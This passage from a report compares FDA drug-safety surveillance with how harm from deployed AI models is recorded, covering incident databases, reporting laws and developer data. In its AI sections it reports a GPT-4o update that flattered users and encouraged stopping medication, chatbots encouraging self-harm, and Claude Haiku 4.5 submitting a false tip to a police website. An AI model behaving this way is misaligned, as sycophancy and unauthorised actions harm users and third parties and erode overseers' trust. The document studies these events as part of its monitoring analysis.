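The drawback is that the researchers mostly see totals, so they have to send out a new program if they decide to adjust for another illness. They can retrieve the medical histories of selected patients, but they usually can't follow someone who moves to a different insurer. Much of the data is also several months old, so during a shortage of the cancer drug methotrexate in 2023, the FDA turned to a part of the network that was updated more often and to a separate source of health records.

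The FDA now plans to replace the distributed design. In November 2025, it told drug companies that the next version, Sentinel 3.0, would hold the data on a central platform. Under the plan in FDA's *Sentinel 3.0_2026 Updated Market Research* (2026), one contractor would license health data from many sources and supply it to a government-owned platform, and another would provide scientific support. FDA staff would run analyses that contractors run today.

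A central platform should let analysts check an odd result or change an adjustment without waiting for every partner. But it would lack the feature that reassured insurers, so the FDA may have to pay more for data or accept less of it. The current system can keep running until September 2027 under Harvard Pilgrim's contract.

### When are the data good enough?

The core of Sentinel is the Active Risk Identification and Analysis system, or ARIA, which consists of the partners' data and the standard programs. By law, the FDA can order a company to study a serious risk after approval only if it finds that adverse event reports and ARIA will not be sufficient. To order a clinical trial, it must also find that a study that isn't a trial would not be enough.

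FDA reviewers therefore check whether ARIA can identify the right patients, the drug and its comparator, the harm, and the confounders, and whether the standard programs can run the analysis. If ARIA passes, the FDA does the study itself. If it fails on any of these points, the agency can require the company to do a study.

The FDA often finds ARIA insufficient for assessing a safety concern. By the end of 2024, it had found ARIA sufficient for 26 serious risks tied to the approval of 11 drugs. From 2022 to 2024 alone, it found ARIA insufficient for 134 safety concerns, 125 of which arose before approval. The Sentinel Operations Center recorded one or more reasons for each concern, excluding those about unexpected harm in pregnancy.

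| Reason ARIA was insufficient, 2022–2024 | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| Missing structured clinical data, such as laboratory results | 60 |
| Diagnosis codes can't identify the condition well enough | 43 |
| Nobody has validated a way to find the condition from codes | 25 |
| The information is only in clinical notes | 25 |
| Patients are not followed for long enough | 25 |
| The study needs another data source, such as causes of death | 21 |
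| Records don't show over-the-counter medicines | 9 |
| Too few patients | 3 |
| Too little hospital data | 2 |
| The standard programs can't do the analysis | 1 |

Having too few patients was the problem for only three of the safety concerns that Sentinel could not assess. Adding more insurers would therefore help little unless they could supply more detail about each person.

The FDA can also set a strict standard for identifying a harm. Eight concerns involved progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a rare brain infection. Researchers already had a method for finding it in insurance claims, and 90% of the cases the method identified were real. The FDA still wanted either a review of medical charts or a method developed in people with multiple sclerosis, the patients who would take the drugs. Multiple sclerosis also damages the brain, so the existing method might make more errors in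 that group.

The drug companies' negotiators told the FDA on December 4, 2025, that they expected ARIA to replace more company studies as it matured. At the next meeting, the agency answered that better links between data sources and better methods could solve many of the problems. It has started to link claims to electronic health records for more than 25 million people, which would supply many of the missing test results. But the Sentinel Operations Center expects that no improvement to the program will help in many of the cases under the second reason in the table, because codes describe some conditions too poorly in any kind of electronic record.

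### What the FDA did with the answers

*Six Years of FDA's Postmarket Active Risk Identification and Analysis System (ARIA)*, by Maro, Nguyen and colleagues, reviews the system's use from 2016 to 2021. The FDA had used it to evaluate 133 safety concerns. The agency had closed 54 (41%) with a regulatory decision, and the other 79 were still in progress.

From 2022 to 2024, Sentinel's results also reassured the FDA more often than they led it to act. The FDA worked on 86 studies in that period and concluded in 17 that a safety concern needed no action for the time being. Sentinel's results contributed to four label changes, one product withdrawal, five reviews of applications for approval and two advisory committee meetings.

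By December 2025, the FDA had counted 784 Sentinel analyses completed since 2016, which had contributed to 12 label changes and four public safety communications. Voluntary reports have led to far more warnings. The FDA acted on 322 of the signals it published from those reports between 2008 and 2019.

That comparison understates how useful Sentinel is, because researchers often use it to investigate questions raised elsewhere. For instance, FDA staff read a published case of an infant who developed dangerously low blood sugar while taking nadolol, one of a class of blood pressure drugs called beta-blockers. One case could not show how many children were at risk, and doctors often prescribe these drugs to children for unapproved uses. The FDA used Sentinel to find out how many children took beta-blockers and how often they had low blood sugar. It considered the results alongside voluntary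 reports, other published cases and poison center data, then added a warning to the whole class of drugs.

Sentinel has also helped the FDA remove restrictions. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia that other treatments have not helped, can cause a severe shortage of white blood cells. From 2015 a national program required regular blood tests and a record of the results. FDA researchers used Sentinel to examine how often patients had the tests and how often the shortage occurred. After seeing these and other data, an advisory committee voted 14 to 1 in November 2024 that the requirement to document the tests was unnecessary for safe use. The FDA ended the program in June 2025. It also ended restrictions on alosetron, a bowel drug, after Sentinel data showed that the rate of a serious complication stayed consistent with the drug's label when earlier rules were relaxed.

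These counts record what the FDA did after each study, not how often the studies were right. Mini-Sentinel's unadjusted comparison of dabigatran and warfarin shows that even a very large database can give a misleading answer.

### Searching without a suspect

In the studies described so far, researchers chose the harm in advance. TreeScan, a free program that the FDA uses with Sentinel's data, instead searches thousands of diagnoses for any that occur unusually often after people start a drug. Diagnosis codes form a tree, in which broad branches such as heart disease divide into narrower ones and eventually into specific diagnoses. TreeScan tests the branches at every level.

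Testing whole branches helps because doctors may record the same harm under several codes. Suppose three related diagnoses each occur four times among a drug's users, when 1.5 cases of each would be expected. Chance alone would produce four or more cases of any one diagnosis about 7% of the time, so none of the three looks remarkable. Together they total 12 cases, when 4.5 would be expected, and chance alone would produce a total that high only about once in 400 times.

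But a tree with 1,000 branches of that size would still produce two or three such results by chance. TreeScan simulates many datasets in which the drug is harmless and records the most extreme branch result in each. A branch in the real data raises an alert only if its result is more extreme than the one recorded in, say, 95% of the simulations. This limits the chance of a false alarm across the whole tree, but like a sequential test, it can't correct for a poor comparison group.

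In 2022 the FDA tried TreeScan on three drugs, covering all outcomes except cancers and those related to pregnancy. For semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and weight loss, it produced alerts for nausea, vomiting, diarrhea and constipation, which are all known side effects. It also produced alerts for obesity and sleep apnea, which are common in people who receive the drug and are probably reasons for taking it or related illnesses. The method could find real harms, but someone with medical knowledge still had to separate them from the other alerts.

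The FDA then made these searches routine for widely used new drugs and had run them on eight products by December 2025. According to the Sentinel Operations Center, two of the searches produced alerts that the agency formally investigated. The agency closed both investigations after a preliminary review, so it had not yet discovered a new harm through TreeScan.

This may partly reflect the choice of drugs. The FDA required at least 25,000 new users for the pilots, and trials and voluntary reports had probably already revealed most of the common side effects of such popular products. A harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people would cause only two or three extra cases among 25,000 users, too few to stand out in a search of thousands of diagnoses.

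European researchers have had similar results with other methods. Norén and colleagues describe a project that reviewed about 500 statistical signals from British primary care records, dismissed more than 400 in the first check, and found no new adverse reactions. In another project, searches of electronic health records produced a higher rate of false positives than searches of voluntary reports. Doctors who send reports already suspect the drug, while a search of health records also picks up illnesses that follow a prescription by chance.

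### Why weekly monitoring suits vaccines better than drugs

Repeated testing of new data, which the VSD has done for vaccines since 2005, remains unusual for drugs. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* found no such studies of products other than vaccines, but this is weak evidence because its search covered only vaccine studies. Sentinel's record also suggests this. Although the FDA has added sequential testing to Sentinel's standard programs, the Sentinel Operations Center describes a demonstration with COVID-19 treatments, not a regular program for new drugs.

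The review gives two reasons for the difference. A vaccination happens on a single day, and many of its possible harms appear within a few weeks, so researchers know when to look. Health authorities also recommend vaccines to large healthy populations, so enough people for a study can receive one soon after approval. COVID-19 treatments resemble vaccines in some ways, because patients took them briefly and many people needed them at once.

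People may take a drug for years, stop, and start again. If the harm develops slowly, early data can make the drug look much safer than it is. Suppose 100,000 people start a drug on the same day, half of the remaining users stop each year, and the drug doubles the risk of heart attack, but only after two years of use. For the first two years, the relative risk is 1. After three years, only about 14% of the total time people have spent on the drug comes after the two-year mark, so the relative risk over all three years is about 1.14. A sequential test would need many heart attacks to detect such a small increase, and ordinary bias could easily produce one as large.

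Researchers can look separately at people who have taken the drug for more than two years, but they have to suspect a delayed harm first, and they have fewer patients to study. In this example, only 25,000 of the original 100,000 are still taking the drug after two years, and some will have changed insurers and disappeared from the data.

Use of new drugs also usually grows slowly. From 2022 to 2024, the FDA had plans to use ARIA to study 12 drugs after approval. For seven of them, researchers were still waiting to see whether enough people would take the drug to make a study feasible. Checking the data every week would not have increased the number of patients.

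Choosing a comparison group is also difficult. People take most drugs because they are ill, and the illness may cause the event under study. Researchers often compare these patients with people taking a different drug for the same condition, but doctors may prescribe the newer drug to sicker patients or those the older drug has not helped. Adjusting for this requires detailed medical information, which claims often lack. Even for vaccines, the FDA's rapid monitoring of Medicare records produced signals that took many months to explain.

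### Is Sentinel too slow?

Some Sentinel studies have taken years. The FDA approved ustekinumab, which suppresses the immune system, for Crohn's disease in September 2016 and used ARIA to study the risk of serious infection. The study took until at least 2023, and the FDA then concluded that the existing warning was adequate. If the risk had been higher than the label suggested, patients could have been taking the drug for seven years before the FDA learned this from the study.

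The FDA has also spent years on questions about modafinil and armodafinil, two drugs that treat excessive sleepiness. In 2019, data from a pregnancy registry suggested that they might cause heart defects in babies. The FDA's first two Sentinel analyses, finished by 2020, found no association. An analysis in 2022 also found no association with other birth defects. In September 2025, the agency was still reviewing that result.

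The network caused only part of these delays. The first modafinil analyses took a year or two, and most of the remaining time went to deciding what else to study and reviewing the results. Any study of a new drug, no matter who runs the study, has to wait until enough people have taken the drug.

Company studies are often slow too. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, reports that an analysis of FDA data found hundreds of required studies running behind schedule. These delays are a good reason to use ARIA when the data are sufficient, because the FDA can then start a study without depending on the manufacturer. They also make ARIA's gaps more serious, since a risk the FDA can't study with ARIA may have to wait for a delayed company study.

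## What is recorded today about harm from deployed AI models?

AI models have no counterpart to Sentinel. The public learns about the harm they do mostly from news stories, because the laws that require companies to report incidents cover few companies and only severe events. Developers have much better data, since most conversations with commercial models pass through their servers, but they have published only a few figures from it.

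### Collections built from news stories

The two best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how each one works.

Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether each describes an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. By mid-2026 the database held 1,460 incidents. It had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors, so the incident count depends a good deal on what a small group of people happens to read.

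The OECD monitor is mostly automated. Language models sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to an incident) and unrelated stories. The monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It groups articles only within a four-day window, so it may count a death as a second incident if a lawsuit brings new coverage months later.

Counts from either collection can be badly misleading. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for cases in which chatbots contributed to self-harm in the United States, and found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, 1 case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, matching entries rose from 2 to 12, but the estimated number of harms rose from 2 to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of that increase came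 from two entries about large groups, one of them based on OpenAI's estimate of how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking.

As with voluntary reports about drugs, the counts depend on use and reporting as well as on harm, and people probably report only a small share of harms. Someone has to notice the harm, connect it to AI, keep a record and tell a reporter. The people who run the collection then have to find the story and accept it under their definition. If half of the remaining cases passed each of these six steps, fewer than 2% would be counted. A shocking chatbot reply to an American teenager is likely to be counted, but a credit-scoring model that quietly penalizes certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country is unlikely to be.

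News stories about incidents also arrive late. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles and found that reports appeared an average of 170 days after the event. Autonomous vehicles are unusually easy to monitor because California requires companies to report collisions and miles driven, so researchers can compare news reports with the number of collisions per mile. For deepfakes, the same researchers had to estimate use from the number of people who had bookmarked the software on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

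Incident collections can also generate publicity. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model" in a blog post. Four days later, *The Guardian* reported the claim as the finding of a study.

### Separating harm from use

Mengesha and colleagues propose using such data to classify how a harm is changing. An analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure in two successive periods, using surveys, company figures or experts' guesses when nobody has measured them directly. The problem is "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling, "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per exposure is rising, and "receding" if both are falling.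 If the estimates are too uncertain, the analyst does not classify the problem.

Their main example asks how often AI systems encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when American users sought support.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
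| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

To get the first row, the researchers estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of users had such a conversation each week, the rate OpenAI reported in October 2025 for signs of suicidal planning among ChatGPT users. For the second row, they used OpenAI's comparison of how its successive models responded to difficult conversations about suicide. From this, they estimated that about 60% of responses were harmful until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

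The researchers classify the problem as mitigating, with medium confidence. More people received harmful responses in 2025, but each conversation was less likely to contain one. They guessed that the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. In simulations with those margins, 59% of the results were mitigating, 32% were unclassifiable and 10% were escalating.

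This conclusion depends almost entirely on OpenAI's grading of its own models. The estimates of harm and exposure both use the number of users and the 0.15% rate, so these largely cancel when dividing harm by exposure. That leaves the share of responses that were harmful, which the researchers took from OpenAI's test and applied to every other company's chatbots. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones, and the estimate of 4 million harmful responses is probably too high as well. The estimate also combines teenagers with adults, although most of the widely reported suicides involved teenagers.

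Comparing whole years also hides changes within them. On the same assumptions, chatbots gave about 31,000 harmful responses a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,000 a week in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). The weekly number ended roughly where it started, even though the annual total rose by two thirds. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses a rise and fall within a period.

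It works less well for deliberate misuse, because attackers hide their activity and failed attacks go unreported. The researchers could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

### What the law makes companies report

The European Union's AI Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems and for the most powerful general-purpose models. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education and law enforcement, or as safety components of regulated products. Under *Article 73*, their providers must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where the incidents occurred. An incident is serious if it leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider has 15 days after learning of the incident to report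 it, 10 if someone has died, and two if it disrupts critical infrastructure.

The provider must report an incident once it has established that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. This rule should produce fewer irrelevant reports than VAERS receives, but it will also miss harms that nobody yet connects with the system. Few doctors, for example, connected heart attacks with rofecoxib.

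This duty has not yet taken effect. An EU amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment did not change the date of Article 73 itself, but the article will have little effect until the rules that define a high-risk system apply. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a summary from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same two dates for incident reporting. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) was based on a start in August 2026.

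Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. The Commission was going to impose a standard template for monitoring plans, but the amendment replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that the Act considers a systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026), the rules for these models have applied since August 2, 2025, and enforcement began a year later. A voluntary Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and asks companies to monitor their models after release. Neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to analyze the data.

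California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline. Mengesha and colleagues say both laws cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. As of May 2026, they knew of no other jurisdiction with mandatory reporting specific to AI.

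| Law | Who must report | Who receives the reports | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities, which notify the Commission | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | California Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
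| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | New York State | January 2027 |

None of these laws creates a public database of individual reports. In California, the reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027.

These laws would mostly not cover the harm in Mengesha and colleagues' case study. If a user died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged it, Article 55 might require a report, but only if the developer learned of the death and thought its model was a likely cause. Article 73 would probably not apply, because a general chatbot is not one of the listed high-risk uses. California's definition of a catastrophe requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. Harmful replies that led to no known injury would not have to be reported anywhere.

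### Reports on AI medical devices

AI products that the FDA regulates as medical devices have a reporting system like the one for drugs. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found only 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 for 823 AI devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 63% of the reports. The researchers write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%, but their table gives 82% for the four most-reported types of product.

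As with drug reports, these totals can't show whether the two products fail more often, have more users, or have manufacturers that take reporting more seriously. All 943 reports omitted the place where the event happened, and 32% omitted the date, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general. Only two reports were classified as deaths, and neither description suggested that the device was responsible.

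Babic and colleagues argue that the forms suit broken hardware better than AI. A model may perform worse on patients who differ from those in its training data, or slowly become less accurate as the patient population changes. In both cases the device works normally for each patient, so no single event looks like a malfunction. Someone would have to compare error rates between groups or over time to notice either problem.

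Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. Just 52 had any report in the FDA's database. The researchers also searched safety notices from 18 European countries, and combining the two sources shows how well they track recalls:

| | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
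| At least one report or notice | 77 | 21 (27%) |
| None | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

A device with a report or notice was ten times as likely to have been recalled as one without, so these sources contain useful information. But some notices may have announced the recall itself, which would exaggerate the association. Half of the recalled devices had no report or notice, so manufacturers or regulators must have found those problems some other way.

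It is still unknown how often medical AI harms patients. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of the evidence, found no estimate of harms per person exposed. It cites an analysis of 266 device reports, 16% of which described actual harm, but that figure does not measure the share of patients harmed.

### What developers publish from their own traffic

Developers can count both events and users, which is not possible with the news collections or the device reports. OpenAI published the best-known figures in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. In a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users by that December, so if the rates had stayed the same, about 1.3 million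 and 600,000 people a week would have shown these signs, respectively.

OpenAI worked with clinicians to define the signs of distress, then estimated how often they appeared in its traffic. It warned that small differences in method can change the results considerably when an event is this rare. For instance, if 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis, and a classifier finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users, the measured rate would be 0.17%, more than twice the true rate.

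These figures describe users' distress, which may have nothing to do with ChatGPT. They are closer to a count of everyone who fell ill after a vaccination than to an estimate of harm from the vaccine. To learn whether ChatGPT causes or worsens distress, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, or with the same users before they started.

OpenAI also had clinicians grade its models' responses to difficult conversations. The shares of harmful responses in the self-harm case study come from those grades. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so even with perfect data, people would disagree about how many responses were harmful.

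Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has taken a broader approach with a tool called Clio. A model summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and the software groups similar summaries and describes each group. To protect privacy, analysts see the groups instead of the conversations, and Clio discards any group with too few users. The grouping lets the company find uses it didn't think to look for, much as TreeScan searches for diagnoses that nobody suspected. But discarding small groups could also remove evidence of harms that affect only a few people.

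Clio's developers also acknowledge that it can't establish what a user intended or what happened after the conversation, and that patterns among Claude's users may not hold for other systems. Rao and colleagues cite these limits in their report for NIST.

### Two problems that took weeks to find

A company with direct access to its model's traffic can still be slow to detect faults. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by Anthropic in September 2025, explained why Claude's answers had become worse that summer. The first fault began on August 5, when the company's systems started sending about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to the wrong type of server. Two more faults followed in late August. A routine change on August 29 made the first fault worse, and at its peak on August 31 it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4, 30 days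 after the problem began.

Users had been complaining throughout August, but at first the company could not distinguish their complaints from the usual level of complaints. Its own tests had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have shown them what was wrong. The company therefore relied largely on voluntary reports, even though it had millions of conversations on its servers.

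The second case arose in Anthropic's own testing or internal use. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed the incident that October, along with other unintended actions its models had taken on real websites. The tip had been marked as spam, and police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable," according to *Fortune* and *The Business Times*. The delay is discouraging because a company should find it easier to monitor its own tests than the public's use.

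Neither case seems to meet the thresholds in the California or New York laws, since nobody died and Anthropic did not lose control of a model in a way that injured anyone. The public knows the details because the company chose to publish them.

### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues ran three workshops in April and May 2025 for about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. The workshops collected participants' opinions, which can't show how common each problem is, but several of their complaints concern things that drug surveillance depends on.

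Participants asked whether anyone had established a baseline for how a system normally performs, and how large a change should trigger a review. They often lacked reliable correct answers to check a model's output against. When a test did reveal an anomaly, it was unclear how anyone should respond.

Participants also knew too little about who was exposed. One pointed out that the stakes depend on whether the users are children, doctors or people in elder care, which developers often can't tell without collecting personal information. Employees use AI tools on personal accounts that their employers can't see. A developer that sells access to its model may not know what its customers have built with it, while the customers know little about how the model works. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the developer may not be able to see how they are used.

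Participants also did not know where to report bad behavior by a model, as opposed to a security flaw, and each incident database has its own criteria. Asking users for feedback has limits, because most ignore pop-up surveys and those who respond tend to be unhappy. The timestamps and details in a report can identify someone even if it contains no name.

Some of the obstacles were financial or legal. Monitoring is expensive, especially when people must read long records of an AI agent's work, and customers may not want to pay for it. Companies that share what they find may reveal trade secrets or expose themselves to lawsuits. Participants saw few incentives to report incidents voluntarily. One complained that approval for even a low-risk field study could take months, and the technology may have changed by then.

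## Where does the comparison between a medicine and an AI model hold, and where does it fail?

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can count its uses more completely than the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD) can count vaccinations, and it can withdraw a faulty version within days. Harm is harder to measure, because much of it happens after the conversation ends. The company that made the model also holds the data, whereas the insurers in Sentinel do not make the drugs they help to study. Most proposals for monitoring AI have borrowed from voluntary reporting, although the main advantages of AI data are the ones active surveillance needs.

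### What the proposals borrow

In 2021 Peter Embi, a physician who studies health data, proposed the term "algorithmovigilance," modeled on pharmacovigilance, for monitoring health care algorithms and preventing their adverse effects. In a statement from the Regenstrief Institute, he argued that an algorithm's performance changes with the data, the setting and the people using it, so someone has to keep checking it. *Enabling Effectiveness, Safety, and Equity via Algorithmovigilance* (Embi, 2024) describes a working system at Vanderbilt that combines a dashboard with a team that collects and responds to reports of adverse events.

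*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) suggests AI counterparts for several drug safety practices. A case report would give the model's version, the other software involved and the sequence of events, because automatic logs often leave out the clinical situation. Hospitals would code these reports with a shared vocabulary, as drug regulators do. Each AI system would also come with a list of known adverse events, sorted by frequency from "very common" (at least 1 in 10) to "very rare" (fewer than 1 in 10,000). As with voluntary reports on drugs, case reports alone could not supply those frequencies.

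*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes a government reporting system for AI in general. Developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, and anyone could report less serious ones. The paper recommends starting narrowly because broad rules could swamp an agency with poor reports. The system would also protect companies from punishment if they report promptly and have not been willfully negligent. There is a precedent in aviation, where pilots who report safety problems to a system run by NASA receive some protection from the aviation regulator's penalties.

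A legal duty to report does not guarantee timely data. The law professor Nicholson Price writes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (2026) that manufacturers send the FDA almost 97% of the reports it receives on medical devices. Nearly a third of device reports arrive late, most of those by more than six months. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that reports can't show the size of a risk without figures on use. Their survey of 11 reporting systems includes the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD). The VSD is active surveillance, however, and a reporting system could not copy its weekly tests.

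*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which people affected by a particular AI system would report their problems to an administrator, who would analyze the reports together and act on patterns. VAERS already handles reports this way. By contrast, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Academic researchers have found patterns in those complaints that replies to individual customers would not reveal.

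Dai and colleagues' main example is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025. Users complained online that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. Dai and colleagues point out that this fault was unusually easy to notice and share, because it affected nearly everyone and produced funny or alarming screenshots. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives whose delusions had grown over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. OpenAI did not respond as quickly to those accounts, and published its figures on signs of psychosis and mania only in October.

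### The parts compared

The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* (2024) calls an "FDA for AI" a "blunt metaphor" and recommends asking which of the agency's methods suit which parts of the AI industry. Some parts of a surveillance system also transfer to AI better than others.

| Part | Medicines | AI models | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Recorded dose or prescription | Logged request to a known version | Good, often better than in medicine |
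| Outcome | Diagnosis, checked against medical charts | Judgment that a response was harmful | Poor for harm outside the conversation |
| Risk window | Days or weeks, based on biology | Immediate for some failures, unknown for others | Good for immediate failures only |
| Background rate | Rate of illness without the product | Usually the rate under an earlier version | Weak |
| Comparator | Similar people, or the same people at another time | Users randomly assigned to another version | Very good for differences between versions |
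| Data holder | Insurers and health plans | The developer | Poor |
| Response to a signal | Warning, pause or withdrawal | Repair, restriction or return to an earlier version | Good, and faster |

### Exposure and changing versions

A developer's logs can show the account, time and model version for every request to its servers. They are available almost immediately, while insurance claims can take months to arrive. But Rao and colleagues report that companies can find it hard to combine logs from the many parts of a large system. This engineering problem is probably easier to solve than finding vaccinations that nobody billed to a health plan.

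But the log doesn't list everyone the model affects. Dai and colleagues would accept reports from ChatGPT users' friends and relatives, who may never have used it themselves. The victim of a deepfake doesn't appear in the log of the model that produced it either.

A vaccine usually stays the same for years, so analysts can keep adding cases until they have enough. An AI model may change within weeks. A popular chatbot gets enough traffic to reveal a common, immediate failure within a few days, but a harm that develops slowly is harder to study because the user may have talked to several versions before it appears. Analysts can combine data from the versions, but they then have to assume that the risk was similar in each.

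The FDA partly addresses this problem for AI medical devices by letting a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes with its original application, then make those changes without a new review. Under such a plan, the maker of software that assesses skin lesions could add new smartphone cameras after testing them, but it could not start selling a version for patients to use without a doctor. These plans make it easier to know which product people used. They are less helpful for language models because, as Price notes, the documents and instructions a user supplies can change a model's answers without a new version.

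### Outcomes and risk windows

The VSD counts diagnoses that doctors made in order to treat patients. An AI log contains no diagnoses, so developers usually rely on a classifier, often another AI model, to judge which responses were harmful. If a developer replaces the classifier, the measured rate can change even though the monitored model has not. The VSD had the same problem when health plans became better at recording seizures. A developer that has kept old conversations can correct for this more easily by running the new classifier on them.

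Checking the classifier requires reliable answers, which are often slow or expensive to obtain. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends separate statistical tests for whether the data a model receives have changed and whether its performance has worsened. The test of incoming data doesn't need correct answers, so it can run all the time. However, a change in the data is only a reason to investigate, because the model may handle the new cases well. The paper cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release, so few companies seem to have planned for either test.

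Harm that happens outside the log is a more serious problem. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, the log records the recommendation but not whether anyone followed it. Price cites a study of reports on AI medical devices that found problems with how people used the device were four times as likely to harm patients as technical faults. The device's records might show nothing wrong when the problem is how someone used it.

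*A global log for medical AI* (2025) proposes a standard record, called MedLog, that would link each use of a medical AI system to its output, the patient's outcome and any feedback. Hospitals could plausibly build this because they already record what happens to their patients. The developer of a general chatbot has no such records, and could link conversations to hospital or death records only by identifying its users, which many of them would not accept.

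The risk window is clear for some failures. A user who asks an AI agent to tidy a folder will usually notice soon if it deleted the wrong files. But a security flaw in AI-written code may do no damage until an attacker finds it months later, and the delusions described on Reddit developed over weeks. These harms resemble the effects of a drug that people take for years, which are also hard to study with Sentinel.

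### Background rates and comparators

Suicide has a background rate, but people who discuss suicide with a chatbot already differ from the general population, so the rates in the two groups are not directly comparable. Harmful chatbot responses have no background rate, because there would be no responses without the chatbot. The developer can instead compare their rate with the rate under an earlier version, but this historical comparison will mislead if the users or their requests have changed.

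When COVID-19 reached hospitals in 2020, models that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, became much less accurate because the patients were different. This can happen even if a model does not change, which is a good reason to monitor "locked" models, which do not update themselves. A trade association of device manufacturers had told the FDA that such models might not need monitoring after release.

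Developers can avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning users to the old or the new version over the same period. The two groups will then differ in age, health and habits only by chance. Developers routinely test software this way, but the FDA could not do so when it compared dabigatran with warfarin.

Randomly assigning users to two versions of a model can't reveal a harm that both versions cause equally. The VSD's study of MMRV had the same limit, because it compared the combined vaccine with separate injections, which also cause some seizures. To learn whether chatbots worsen delusions at all, researchers would need a comparison group that doesn't use chatbots.

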